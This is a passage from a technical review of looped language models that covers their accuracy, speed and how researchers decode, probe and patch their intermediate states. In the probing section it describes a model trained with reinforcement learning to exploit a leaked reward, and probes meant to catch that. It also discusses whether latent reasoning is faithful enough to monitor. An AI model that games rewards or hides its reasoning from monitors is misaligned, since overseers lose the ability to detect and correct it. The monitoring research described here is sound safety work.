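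Removing the written solutions as training targets lowered the largest model's accuracy from 70.0% to 63.3%, and using only one placeholder per step lowered it to 49.7%. The number of loops had a larger effect, with versions trained with two, four and six loops scoring 14.6%, 52.6% and 70.0%. The two-loop version did far worse than a model trained to answer immediately, which scored 38.3%. Too few loops apparently leave the placeholders in a state that interferes with answering, so part of the gain from adding loops only reverses that harm. Running a seventh loop after training with six didn't help.

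LOTUS cut the time spent on reasoning from 339 to 133 milliseconds per question when the written steps were short formulas. When they were full sentences, the time fell from 964 to 141 milliseconds, with almost the same accuracy (68.1%, compared with 68.4% for written reasoning). LOTUS was faster even though it used more computation. Six loops over 150 positions amount to 900 passes through the model, while a written solution that fits in those positions takes at most 150. Fan and colleagues timed one question at a time, so a busy server would probably gain less.

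Loops can therefore replace written steps when a model answers, but LOTUS needed 385,000 worked examples to learn to do this. It has room for six steps, which is enough for 99% of GSM8K problems. When a solution is longer, it writes out the remaining steps as text, so the loops shorten the chain of thought instead of replacing it. Huginn was not trained to move its reasoning into the loops, and its loops add to the chain of thought. Fan and colleagues tested LOTUS only on mathematics. It averaged 63.9% on three other sets of problems, compared with 62.1% for written reasoning, but those were also arithmetic word problems.

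### A tiny model for grid puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a looped model with only about 7 million parameters, solved 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few examples. (The ARC school science questions are unrelated.) TRM is a relative of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It keeps two hidden states and updates them in three outer cycles, with four to six inner cycles, before it gives an answer (Wang, 2026, *What Does It Mean for a Model to 'Think'?*).

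Wang attributes the result to this repetition, not to scale. To test whether the type of layer inside the loop mattered, Wang and co-authors replaced TRM's transformer layers with a mixture of attention and Mamba-2, a kind of recurrent layer. They kept the same cycles and nearly the same number of parameters. With two attempts per puzzle, the official measure, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.9%. With one attempt, it stayed at about 40.5%. TRM's performance evidently doesn't depend on one kind of layer. But both versions ran the same cycles, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the cycles contribute.

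TRM's official score depends on how well voting picks out a good answer, as well as on how well the loops find one. TRM produces an average of 267 different candidate answers per puzzle and ranks them by how often they occur. Its first choice was right for 40.8% of the puzzles, but the correct answer was among its top 100 for 60.5%.

The best design also varied with the puzzle. On Sudoku, a version that mixed information across the grid without attention did better than both the original and the hybrid. On large mazes, the hybrid solved 80.6% and the original 60.8%, although unstable training makes those figures preliminary. TRM works on grids and has no chain of thought for its loops to replace, so its scores are a poor guide to how much the same number of loops would help a language model.

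## Reading the intermediate states

Benchmark scores show whether extra loops help, but not what the model computes in them. Every loop ends in a hidden state of the same shape, and the model turns the last one into a prediction. A researcher can decode the earlier states the same way to see which tokens rank highest.

### Two ways to decode a loop

Ouro has no closing layers, so its readout follows each loop directly. Huginn has two closing layers between its core and its readout, which leaves a choice. If $s$ is a hidden state, $C$ stands for the closing layers and Norm rescales a state to a standard size, the two options are

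$$\text{logit lens: } z = \text{Norm}(s)\,W_U \qquad\qquad \text{coda lens: } z = \text{Norm}\big(C(\text{Norm}(s))\big)\,W_U$$

where $z$ holds a score for every token. The logit lens skips the closing layers, although Huginn's training only ever applied $W_U$ to what those layers produce. The coda lens includes them, but in training they received only the state that leaves the fourth and last core layer. They also do some computation of their own, so a token that appears through the coda lens may not have been in the state beforehand.

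Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, compared the two lenses on arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. They instructed Huginn to answer immediately and ran it for 16 loops, which gives $2 + 4 \times 16 + 2 = 68$ layer outputs to decode. On 100 problems, they tracked the rank of the token that the model finally produced. In ordinary transformers, that rank tends to improve smoothly from layer to layer. In Huginn it swung up and down on every loop, and the two lenses swung in opposite directions. These are the top five tokens in one of their examples:

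| State | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After the first core layer | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| After the fourth core layer | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Someone who applied the logit lens at the end of each loop, the obvious place, would have concluded that the model wasn't representing numbers at all. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer, the last in the loop, differs because its output feeds both the closing layers and the start of the next loop.

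In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the logit lens to Huginn on eight chat prompts. The lens's top token matched the token the model went on to write in 15–25% of cases, at a fairly even rate throughout the loops. The probability of that token peaked at the fourth core layer, where Lu and colleagues had found the logit lens least useful. Lu and colleagues followed the answer to arithmetic problems, while Wang and Reid averaged over whole replies, so the best layer for a lens may depend on the text and is worth checking again for each new task.

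Ouro's intermediate states are readable mostly at the ends of loops, where the training loss applied the readout. Wang and Reid found a match in 64–71% of cases there, but in only 1–7% in the middle of a loop. On Wikipedia text, the top token was the same after loop 3 as after loop 4 for 92% of tokens. One layer before the end of loop 4, agreement with the final prediction was only 71%.

Researchers can also adjust a state before decoding it. The tuned lens uses a small linear correction, trained for each depth, to bring the early prediction closer to the final one. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies it to looped models. The Jacobian lens instead derives its correction from the model. Wang and Reid measured how small changes in a state affect a later state and averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a matrix $J$. To decode a state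 $s$, they passed $Js$ to the readout. They fitted separate lenses aimed at the ends of different loops, because a lens aimed at the very end showed little except punctuation in Ouro's first three loops.

### Looking for the middle step

A person working out 2 × 3 + 1 first gets 6 and then 7. If Huginn did the same over its loops, 6 should rise through the rankings first, then 7.

Lu and colleagues gave Huginn 2,000 problems, and it answered only 19% correctly. They looked for this pattern in the 67 correctly answered problems whose middle and final results were different single digits. They used the logit lens on the third core layer and the coda lens on the fourth, the layers where each lens worked best. Both digits rose quickly in rank over the first few loops, and on average the final answer ranked above the middle result throughout. In most examples the two digits also swapped ranks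 around the sixth loop, which Lu and colleagues leave for future research. They conclude that there is little evidence of a hidden chain of thought, though their tools may have been too coarse to find one.

These 67 problems may also have been too easy. A model could have memorised the answer to 2 × 3 + 1, or it could compute both results within a loop or two. Harder problems would be a better test, but Huginn can't solve many of them without writing out its reasoning. When Lu and colleagues suppressed its written reasoning on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32 and then stopped improving, even with 256. With written reasoning, accuracy was 24.9% under the same strict scoring.

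In early 2026, Tristan von Busch reached a more hopeful conclusion in a smaller, five-week project decoding Huginn for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. He reproduced the differences between the lenses and found that decoded answers sometimes moved from wrong to right over the loops, on both arithmetic and logic problems. He suggests that latent reasoning may be easier to interpret than people feared. However, his analysis was qualitative, and the shift has several possible explanations. If 6 turns into 7 on the problem above, the 6 could be an intermediate result or just a bad guess. One could tell these apart by counting how often the early answer equals the intermediate result and how often it is some other nearby number. Early answers may also be wrong because Huginn's training rarely stopped after so few loops.

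The clearest intermediate step so far comes from Ouro. Wang and Reid gave the 2.6-billion-parameter model the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In loop 1, the Jacobian lens showed only "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In loop 2 it showed "Italy", which isn't in the prompt and which stayed readable in loops 3 and 4. When the model added 47 and 38, "eighty" appeared at the end of loop 2, but the full answer settled only in loop 4. Huginn answered a chat version of the riddle with the euro, and words for Italy hardly appeared in its states.

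### Models that learned from written steps

Decoding has worked best on models that aren't looped. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and CODI, which feed continuous thoughts back into the model as new positions. They trained GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with each method, using six latent thoughts per question.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed these thoughts. On two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the models nearly always gave the same answer when their latent reasoning was cut short, even with no thoughts at all. The latent models had seemed to reason better than models trained to answer immediately, but the latent models had also been trained on worked solutions. When the researchers trained single models to answer either immediately or after latent reasoning, the two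 modes differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The Coconut paper had interpreted the model's thoughts on these puzzles as a search along several paths at once, which is hard to maintain if the model does just as well without them.

The models did need their thoughts for arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Carmen completes 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the task is to find her total time. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded Coconut's thoughts, the results of the three steps, 30, 40 and 70, each ranked first at some point, in that order, with other tokens ranking first in between. To test this on a large scale, they started from the last step of a known solution and searched backwards, checking whether each step's numbers appeared among the top ten tokens at earlier positions.

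For problems that the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, this search found a complete solution 93% of the time when the numbers being combined could come from the question, and 65% of the time when they had to appear in the thoughts. The other three models' thoughts mostly held results, so their rates were 65–71% when numbers could come from the question and only 8–17% when they couldn't. When the models answered incorrectly, the search still found a correct solution 24–36% of the time. As a check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for solutions to five unrelated problems of the same length. They found at least one of the five only 2–8% of the time, so the search rarely found solutions by chance.

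A second method doesn't need a known solution. It starts with a guess about which calculation a thought represents, then changes one number in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes to match. For example, if the crosswords took 12 minutes each, the 30 should become 36. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, 67% of correct answers had a full chain in which every step passed all three such tests, and 93% had one in which every step passed at least one. Chains were much rarer for incorrect answers, so a missing chain could signal that an answer is wrong.

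These results may not carry over to looped models. Coconut and CODI learned latent reasoning from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that this may be why the models' latent reasoning is readable. Huginn and Ouro were trained mainly to predict ordinary text, and nothing in that training ties a given loop to a given reasoning step. LOTUS is closer to Coconut in this respect, since it also learned from written steps.

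### What the readout misses

Even when a readout is trained on every loop, its predictions don't reflect everything the state contains. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) shows this for the length of the hidden state vector. Most language models normalise the state before the readout, so doubling its length leaves the prediction unchanged. When Sharma and Vu multiplied the final state of Ouro-1.4B by factors from 0.1 to 10, the loss barely changed.

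The length can still affect the next loop. Write the state as $s\,u$, where $s$ is its length and $u$ its direction. In a common design without normalisation between loops, one loop computes

$$s\,u \;\to\; s\,u + b(u)$$

The block normalises its input, so the update $b$ depends only on the state's direction, but the model adds $b$ to the unnormalised state. An update of length 10 at right angles to a state of length 100 turns the state by about 5.7 degrees. If the state has length 10,000, the same update turns it by only 0.06 degrees, and the prediction hardly changes.

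Sharma and Vu trained small models of this design with four loops and a prediction loss after each loop. When the readouts were normalised, the loss didn't depend on the length of the states, so it couldn't limit their growth. The final states had average lengths of 39,207 in a 44-million-parameter model and 56,051 in a 129-million-parameter one. Without normalisation, the lengths were 44 and 77. The smaller model with normalised readouts had a perplexity of 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four, so the last three loops were practically useless. Without normalisation, perplexity fell from 5.14 to 4.94.

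Through the logit lens, such a model's prediction would seem settled after loop 1. A model that had really finished reasoning by then would look the same, so the researcher would have to check the state's length to tell them apart. Ouro normalises its states between loops, which should prevent this growth in length. Sharma and Vu studied only length and leave open what else a readout might not show.

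Length also produced a misleading result in a study of when answers appear. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a 30-million-parameter looped model on 2,000 invented facts and tested it on 340 new questions that combined up to ten of them. The right answer typically became the model's top-ranked answer after one loop for questions with one or two hops, and after four loops for questions with nine or ten.

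The answer appeared suddenly. In the loop where it took first place, the gap between the top two tokens typically changed by 5.8 to 8 logits (the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities). A gap of 6 logits makes one token about 400 times as likely as the other. Big jumps could be normal when two tokens are close to changing places, so Lam-Muir compared these loops with 71 others in which the right answer came similarly close to first place without reaching it. In 96% of cases, the jump was larger than the jumps in nine-tenths of these near misses. No middle step met the study's criterion for being readable, on any loop or at any number of hops.

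Lam-Muir had also reported that the hidden state slowed down when the answer appeared, as if the computation were settling, but withdrew the claim after further controls showed that the slowdown came from changes in the state's length. About 96% of the state's movement after the answer appeared, measured as squared distance, changed only its length.

The model may still have computed the missing middle steps. Ten hops in four loops is more than two per loop, so some middle results may appear and disappear inside a loop, and Lam-Muir decoded only the states at the end of each loop. The model could also store an entity in a form that the readout doesn't recognise. Lam-Muir trained the model with the same recipe and random seed as a published one. The answers arrived in the same way in both models, but Lam-Muir did not test other seeds.

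### Ouro's agreement with itself

Zhu and colleagues make a stronger claim for Ouro, describing its loops as a "causally faithful reasoning trace". Written reasoning can justify an answer that the model has already chosen. They argue that Ouro narrows this gap between reasoning and answer because its intermediate predictions align strongly with its final ones.

Agreement between loops isn't enough to establish this. Ouro is trained to predict the same next token at every loop, so the loops' predictions should often agree however the model reaches its answer. If a model reached "yes" in loop 1 and the next three loops did no further work, all four predictions would still match. An intermediate prediction also contains only the answer so far, whereas a chain of thought includes stated reasons for it.

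Zhu and colleagues test for faithfulness by looking for disagreement between loops. They asked Ouro-1.4B whether pairs of Quora questions meant the same thing, using a dataset with many ambiguous cases. Out of 1,000 pairs, loops 2 and 3 gave the same answer on 551, and loops 2 and 4 on only 361. Probes on the states at the end of one loop didn't reliably predict the next loop's answer. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning, a probe predicted the eventual answer with an AUROC of 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Zhu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's written reasoning hardly affected its answers, while Ouro did revise its answers from loop to loop.

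But changing an answer isn't the same as reasoning about it. Two coin flips would agree on about 500 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, so 361 suggests that loop 2 and loop 4 lean in opposite directions. If loop 2 said "yes" to 90% of the pairs and loop 4 to 30%, without either taking any notice of the questions, they would agree on

$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 34\%$$

of them. A change of bias between loops could therefore explain most of the disagreement. It would help to know how often each loop says "yes" and whether the changes improve accuracy.

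Zhu and colleagues define faithful reasoning as a correct procedure that is causally tied to the answer, so changing an intermediate state should change the answer. They write that they couldn't manipulate the latent process, and they call their test an observational proxy. Wang and Reid later manipulated it in Ouro-2.6B by replacing one concept with another in the hidden states and checking whether the answer changed to match. The answer matched the new concept in 38% of trials when they made the swap in loops 2, 3 and 4, close to the 42% they found in an ordinary transformer, but in only 21% when they made it in loop 2 alone. In the failed cases, the new answer typically ranked 7th at the end of loop 2 and had fallen to 44th by the end of loop 4, as the later loops worked out the original answer again. The final answer therefore often doesn't depend on the prediction decoded after loop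 2.

Agreement between loops can still be useful. Zhu and colleagues propose drafting tokens with an early loop and screening the draft for harmful content before the user sees any output. This only requires the early predictions to resemble the final ones, which developers can measure on the kind of text they care about.

### A perfect probe and its controls

A probe can detect information that the readout misses, but it can also detect information that has nothing to do with the loops. In *When Depth Adds Nothing* (ICML 2026), for example, Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task where the input sometimes leaked a way to get the reward. Someone monitoring the model would want to know about the leak, so Fatima trained probes to detect it from the hidden state after each loop. The probes had an AUROC of 1.0 at every loop, including the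 first.

The probes could get a perfect score by recognising inputs that contained the leak, whatever the model did with them, so the score doesn't establish that the loops reveal when a model is cheating. A probe on the input embeddings, before any loop had run, also scored 1.0, as did a probe on the model before reinforcement learning, when it hadn't yet been rewarded for using the leak. A single bit that recorded whether the input contained the leak scored 0.99.

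To learn something about the loops, a researcher would need inputs that all contain the leak, with the model exploiting it in only some of them. The input alone would then predict exploitation less well, and a probe on the loops could do better. Fatima argues that every study probing a looped model at different depths should include the input baseline.

Other controls rule out other explanations:

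| Control | What a good score on the control would suggest | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the input embeddings | The information was already in the prompt | Fatima |
| Probe on the model before the training being studied | The result doesn't depend on what that training taught | Fatima |
| Probe on an untrained model | A network with random weights preserves the information too | Sesodia and colleagues |
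| Search for the solution to a different problem | The method finds steps almost anywhere | Dilgren and Wiegreffe |
| Rank of an unrelated word, such as "the" | Ranks improve for tokens in general | Lu and colleagues |

The input baseline would also help interpret one of Ouro's safety results. Zhu and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, all beginning with "How to", and plotted the hidden state at the last token of each. The two groups moved further apart as the number of loops increased. The shared opening is a sensible precaution, but words such as "bomb" or "cake" could still separate many of the questions before the first loop. The plot also shows only the directions in which the states vary most, and the groups may already have been separable in other directions.

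Comparisons between loops need to control for each loop's distance from the lens's target. In Huginn, a Jacobian lens works only for the last two loops or so before its target. When Wang and Reid used lenses aimed at loops 4, 8, 12 and 16, concepts seemed to build up as the model ran. This apparent build-up came from the spacing of the lenses. When they added a lens for every loop, so that each state was equally close to a target, the number of readable concepts stayed roughly level through the middle loops.

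### What changes when a state is edited

If "Italy" ranks first in a decoded state and an unrelated word doesn't, the state contains something that the lens decodes as "Italy". With an input baseline, the researcher can also tell whether the model had to compute that information. Neither result shows that the model uses the information. Liang and colleagues give the same caution about their own logit-lens results.

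*MicroLens* (2026) gives an example from an ordinary transformer. On a question about Dallas, the word "Texas" is readable both at the token "Dallas" and at the last token of the prompt. Swapping Texas for another state at "Dallas" changes the answer in 92–98% of cases. After a certain layer, the same swap at the last token almost never changes the answer, although the word is just as readable there.

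In a looped model, a readable answer can also mislead us about how the model maintains it. When Wang and Reid asked Huginn for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable by the third loop and stayed readable until the sixteenth. To test whether the model had stored the answer, they took pairs of prompts that differed in one word. Partway through the loops, they replaced the original input that Huginn receives on every loop with the input from the other prompt, without editing the hidden state. The final answer switched to the new prompt's answer every time, even when only the last few loops received the new input. Huginn was recomputing its answer from the input, with a memory of about two loops. Decoding alone couldn't have shown this, because a stored answer and a recomputed one look the same when decoded.

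Interventions can also be misleading. When Wang and Reid removed the direction for a single concept from loop 2 of Ouro, all 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct. When they removed the ten directions that best described each state, only 6 of the 42 stayed correct. Removing ten random directions did little damage, so the loss came from what the original ten contained. With only the first edit, a researcher would have dismissed a loop that most of the answers needed. An edit can also push a model into a state it would never reach by itself, and its effect may fit more than one explanation (*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, 2026).

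## Tracing what each loop does

Patching a hidden state can show that an answer depends on it, but not which parts of the model produced or used it. Researchers find those parts by looking for a circuit, a small group of attention heads and feed-forward steps that together carry out a task. Each part of a circuit is identified by its layer, the token position where it acts and, in a looped transformer, the loop in which it runs.

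Looping gives the researcher fewer weights to study. Ouro-1.4B applies 96 layers to each token but has only 24 sets of layer weights. But a head that finds a name on loop 1 might compare two numbers on loop 3, and the researcher would then have to describe what it does on each loop.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* reports that researchers have found attention heads that change function between loops in looped vision transformers, and it tests for the same change in language models. It compares how far each head's attention pattern moves between loops with the distance between two different heads' patterns. About half of the movement is common to all heads, and this shared movement grows and shrinks with the size of the hidden state's update (correlations of 0.91 to 0.99). Someone studying a single head could mistake the shared movement for a change in that head's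 function.

### States that settle into a cycle

A head will keep the same job if its input stops changing. A state $X^*$ is a fixed point of the shared block $S$ if another loop leaves it as it was:

$$S(X^*) = X^*$$

As a toy example, take a block with two layers and a state that is a single number. Layer A halves the number and layer B adds 3. Starting from 0, the state develops like this:

| Loop | After layer A | After layer B |
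|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 2.625 | 5.625 |
| Limit | 3 | 6 |

The state at the end of each loop approaches 6, since halving 6 and adding 3 gives 6, but the state between the layers approaches 3. The state keeps alternating between 6 and 3, and each layer receives the same input every time.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) prove that this holds for a block with any number of layers. If applying A and then B to $X^*$ gives $X^*$ back, then applying B and then A to $A(X^*)$ gives $A(X^*)$ back. Each layer therefore has its own fixed point, and the state follows a constant cycle through them.

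Attention has to settle too. If $M_t$ is the matrix of one layer's attention weights on loop $t$ and $X_t$ is the state that enters the layer, then

$$\|M_t - M_{t-1}\| \le C\,\|X_t - X_{t-1}\|$$

where $C$ depends on the layer's weights and on how large its inputs can get. Once the state stops moving, every head keeps reading the same tokens in the same proportions.

Blayney and colleagues tested which models settle by running four of them for 128 loops on 256 grade-school maths problems and measuring how far each earlier state was from the final one. Huginn, Parcae and a "retrofitted" Llama (an ordinary model that other researchers had converted into a looped one) all settled quickly. Ouro-1.4B, which was trained with only four loops, kept drifting. Its steps kept shrinking, but shrinking steps can still add up to an unlimited distance, as steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do.

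Even in Huginn, the states of a few tokens never settle. Geiping and colleagues had noticed that some circle indefinitely and others move steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found this in about 0.02% of tokens, or 0.14% with a long system prompt describing the assistant's personality. They set the detection thresholds by eye, so these percentages are rough.

Much of the difference between the models seems to come from their design. In untrained 12-layer models, feeding the input back in on every loop made the state settle under most arrangements of normalisation, though not the one Ouro uses. When the input wasn't fed back in, the state didn't settle under any arrangement.

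Blayney and colleagues also trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number sets how much of the old state carries over to the next loop. They used at most 16 loops in training. When the models ran for more loops than that, perplexity stayed steady with a carry-over of 0.25, but with a carry-over of 1 the state kept growing and perplexity rose.

### Each loop resembles a whole model

The layers of an ordinary transformer fall into rough stages. Early layers tend to mix information between tokens, middle layers build representations useful for tasks such as classification, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. A looped model could spread these stages over all its loops or repeat them in each loop.

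Blayney and colleagues measured mixing by how evenly each token spreads its attention over the tokens before it. The score is 0 if one token gets all the attention and 1 if every token gets the same amount. They compared the scores across the layers of each loop, including any opening and closing layers, with those of a comparable unlooped model.

| Model | Loops in training | Does the state settle? | Correlation with an unlooped model's mixing |
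|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | 32 | yes | 0.89 |
| Parcae, 770 million parameters | 8 on average | yes | 0.81 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | no | 0.47 |
| Huginn | 32 on average | yes | −0.24 |

The retrofitted Llama started out as an ordinary model, so its high score is no surprise. Parcae and, to a lesser extent, Ouro developed stages similar to an ordinary model's while training as looped models. Huginn did not, and Blayney and colleagues suspect the cause is its frequent normalisation, which prevents the few very large values in the hidden state that shape attention in ordinary models. When they removed those values from the retrofitted Llama, its stages also stopped resembling an ordinary model's.

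Ouro has no closing layers, so each loop has to end with a state that the readout can use. The early layers of the next loop partly undo this, and logit-lens accuracy falls before recovering by the end of the loop. This probably explains why Wang and Reid could read Ouro's states mainly at the ends of loops.

A loop isn't always the natural unit, however. Ouro-2.6B was built by duplicating the smaller model's 24 layers, and each of its loops goes through the stages twice.

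Mixing scores measure how widely a head attends, but not what it does with the information. A head could have the same score on two loops while retrieving a different fact on each. To identify the operations, researchers need a task with known correct intermediate results.

### Following a walk through the loops

Sesodia and colleagues used a task in which every intermediate step has a known answer. The prompt lists the 16 links of a closed cycle in shuffled order, followed by a starting node and a number of hops. With a start at node 3 and four hops, the walk might be

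$$3 \to 11 \to 6 \to 2 \to 9$$

and the model has to answer 9. The training loss never asks for the intermediate nodes of a walk.

The main looped model has four layers and runs eight loops, while the ordinary model it is compared with has 32 separate layers. After every layer, Sesodia and colleagues trained probes to identify each node of the walk from the hidden state just before the answer. They counted a node as readable if a probe's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points above that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. These are the layers at which each node first became readable in one run of each model:

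| Node in the example | Looped model | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with extra losses at layers 8, 16 and 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8 (loop 2, layer 4) | 26 | 10 |
| 6 | 11 (loop 3, layer 3) | 28 | 17 |
| 2 | 15 (loop 4, layer 3) | 29 | 22 |
| 9 (answer) | 16 (loop 4, layer 4) | 30 | 24 |

In the looped model, the second and third hops appear at the same layer on successive loops. The ordinary model, which could learn the task only with a lower learning rate, shows nothing beyond the starting node for 25 layers and then produces the whole walk in five. But an ordinary model also produces the walk gradually if its middle layers have to make their own predictions, so a gradual walk doesn't require shared weights.

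The looped models can take a longer route than necessary. On a cycle of 16 nodes, going 12 hops forward leads to the same place as going four back. When Sesodia and colleagues asked a model with 16 loops for the node 12 hops ahead, their probes could read all 12 nodes of the forward walk but never the three intermediate nodes on the shorter way back.

Probes can also detect nodes that the model has finished with. In one run on eight-hop walks, the readout gave little probability to nodes the walk had passed, but probes still detected them for about two more loops. To test whether the model uses what the probes detect, Sesodia and colleagues copied in hidden states from a second walk that started elsewhere on the same cycle. If the second walk starts at 0 and ends at 7, a model that relies on the copied state should answer 7 instead of 9. In two of three runs, the model always gave the second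 walk's answer when the states were copied after loop 2 or later. In the third run, it did so only from loop 6.

This shows that the copied state determines the answer, but not that the block simply looks up the current node's next link on each loop. A stricter test takes the copied state from a prompt with the same start but a different cycle. If the state only records the current node, the model should follow the links in its own prompt from that node. Only one of five runs gave the predicted answer more often than chance, and that run gave it at most 19% of the time. The state probably contains more than the current node, or the model keeps part of the walk at other positions.

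Runs with identical settings also differed in which intermediate nodes could be read. One 16-loop model got 99% of eight-hop questions right, although six of the seven intermediate nodes never became readable.

### What selects the next step

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu and colleagues trained 12 small looped models on eight-hop walks, changing only the random seed. Judging by their most common prediction after each loop, five models moved one hop per loop, two moved two hops per loop until they reached the answer, and the others moved irregularly. Some models also changed speed from one loop to the next. Since the weights are the same on every loop, these changes must come from something in the state entering the loop.

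To test this, they froze a model trained to answer in six loops and inserted a trained linear map $J$ before one further loop:

$$h_7 = F(J(h_6))$$

Here $F$ is the shared block and $h_6$ is the state after six loops. The map changes each token's state separately, so it can't look up links in the graph, and $F$ still has to do that. On a cycle that runs from 0 to 9 and back to 0, an eight-hop walk from 0 ends at 8. One version of $J$ was trained to make the next loop produce 9, and another to make it produce 0, which is two hops on. They succeeded on 99.6% and 98.2% of unseen graphs, respectively, so the same frozen block can advance one hop or two depending on the state it receives.

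The control weakens with repeated applications of the one-hop map. Two applications gave the right node 93.6% of the time, but accuracy fell to 56% after three and about 10% after eight, which is chance for ten nodes.

Wu and colleagues then examined how the state selects the next step. They copied only the second layer's attention weights, which determine where its heads read, from a two-hop run into a one-hop run and left the values unchanged. The share of two-hop answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying the weights in the other direction raised the share of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. So the state selects the next step largely by changing where the heads read. These figures are averages over three models chosen because they used both kinds of step, so other models may respond less clearly.

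They found something similar in Ouro-2.6B with a task in which ten people pass a letter around. They fine-tuned the model on questions about one to four passes, froze it, and trained a map to help it answer questions about up to eight passes. On eight-pass questions, the model got 251 of 256 right with the map and none without it. When they ran the model without the map but copied in the attention weights of just 16 heads from a run with the map, it got 248 right.

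These heads belong to three late layers, and the copying took place on loop 4. Copying attention weights from loop 2 into the same heads on loop 4 gave no right answers, and neither did copying the weights of 16 other heads from the same layers. A description of this circuit therefore has to specify the loop as well as the heads, because on loop 2 these heads weren't attending to the information the answer required.

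### Tracing training examples to loops

A researcher may also want to know which training examples shaped a particular loop. A common method, TracIn, scores how training on example $z$ affects the model's performance on example $z'$. It compares the gradients of the two examples at several saved points in training:

$$I(z, z') = \sum_k \eta_k\, g_k(z) \cdot g_k(z')$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient for the shared weights at saved point $k$ and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate. A positive score suggests that training on $z$ reduced the loss on $z'$.

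Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, split this score by loop. The gradient for a shared weight is the sum of one contribution from each loop, $g_k(z') = \sum_t \phi_{k,t}(z')$, so the influence on loop $t$ is

$$I_t(z, z') = \sum_k \eta_k\, g_k(z) \cdot \phi_{k,t}(z')$$

The scores for each loop add up to the original score. An example that scores +3 on loop 1 and −3 on loop 4 has a total of zero, so the usual method would treat it as irrelevant. Storing every gradient would take far too much memory, so Kaissis and colleagues compress them during the calculation. This introduced an error of about 4% in their test on a 135-million-parameter model.

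They used the method to form a hypothesis about a small model that determines whether a string has an odd number of ones. On the string 0101…, influence rose and fell every four loops. The hidden state cycled through four clusters, and a lookup table from clusters to answers was right on every alternating string they tested. The pattern could have come from the input, since the parity of the running count of ones in 0101… also repeats every four steps. But the same table was about 93% accurate on the ordinary 40-bit test strings, which suggests that the four states are a real part of the model's method.

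On Sudoku, hard training puzzles had significantly more of their influence in the second half of the loops than easy ones, but the difference was small, at about 25% versus 24%.

In a looped chat model with 328 million parameters, the last loop usually accounted for at least half of the total influence, whether the model ran for two loops or 16. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model may keep a hidden count of its loops, because it seems to distinguish the last loops from earlier ones. A simpler possibility, which requires no counter, is that the model's state settles, so each loop weakens the effect of earlier changes. If every loop passed on half of any change in the state, for example, each loop would have twice the influence of the one before it, and the last would account for 53% of the total in a four-loop run and 50% in a 16-loop run. Measuring how quickly a small change to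 the state dies away would help decide between the two explanations.

Kaissis and colleagues also caution that similar gradients don't establish that removing an example would change the model's behaviour. A researcher would have to retrain the model without that example to confirm this.

### Settled or finished

If the block does exactly the same thing on every loop and all positions have reached a fixed point, more loops can't change the prediction, though it may still be wrong. The block keeps computing even after the state has settled. In the toy example, layer A still halves the number and layer B still adds 3, and if B started adding 5 instead, the end-of-loop state would move from 6 to 10. Huginn behaves in much the same way when it recomputes its answer from the input on every loop.

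A model can also reach the right answer without settling on it. Wu and colleagues trained pairs of models on eight-hop walks in eight loops. One model in each pair had a loss only on the final answer, while the other had to predict the next node after every loop. Both learned to give the right answer after loop 8. In all five pairs, when the models ran for a ninth loop, the one trained only on the final answer stayed there, while the other moved on to the next node. So whether a model stays on its answer depends on how it was trained, and continued movement isn't evidence that it is still working on the problem.

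Wu and colleagues point out that a model may still be computing after its prediction stops changing. In Huginn, probes for the right answer to school science questions became more accurate over roughly the first ten loops, then levelled off.

Settling may also limit what a model can do with extra loops. Once the state has settled, each head reads the same tokens on every loop, so the model must finish following any chain of facts, link by link, before then. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning. Their experiment with the carry-over number shows that a stable model can run for longer without getting worse, but not that it can solve harder problems.

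### From small models to language models

The clearest accounts of individual loops come from models with at most about 26 million parameters, trained on one task with a fixed number of loops. That task became much harder when Sesodia and colleagues doubled the cycle to 32 nodes. One of their three looped models mastered walks of up to six hops, another mastered none, and the third mastered only one-hop walks. The ordinary 32-layer model never got beyond one hop.

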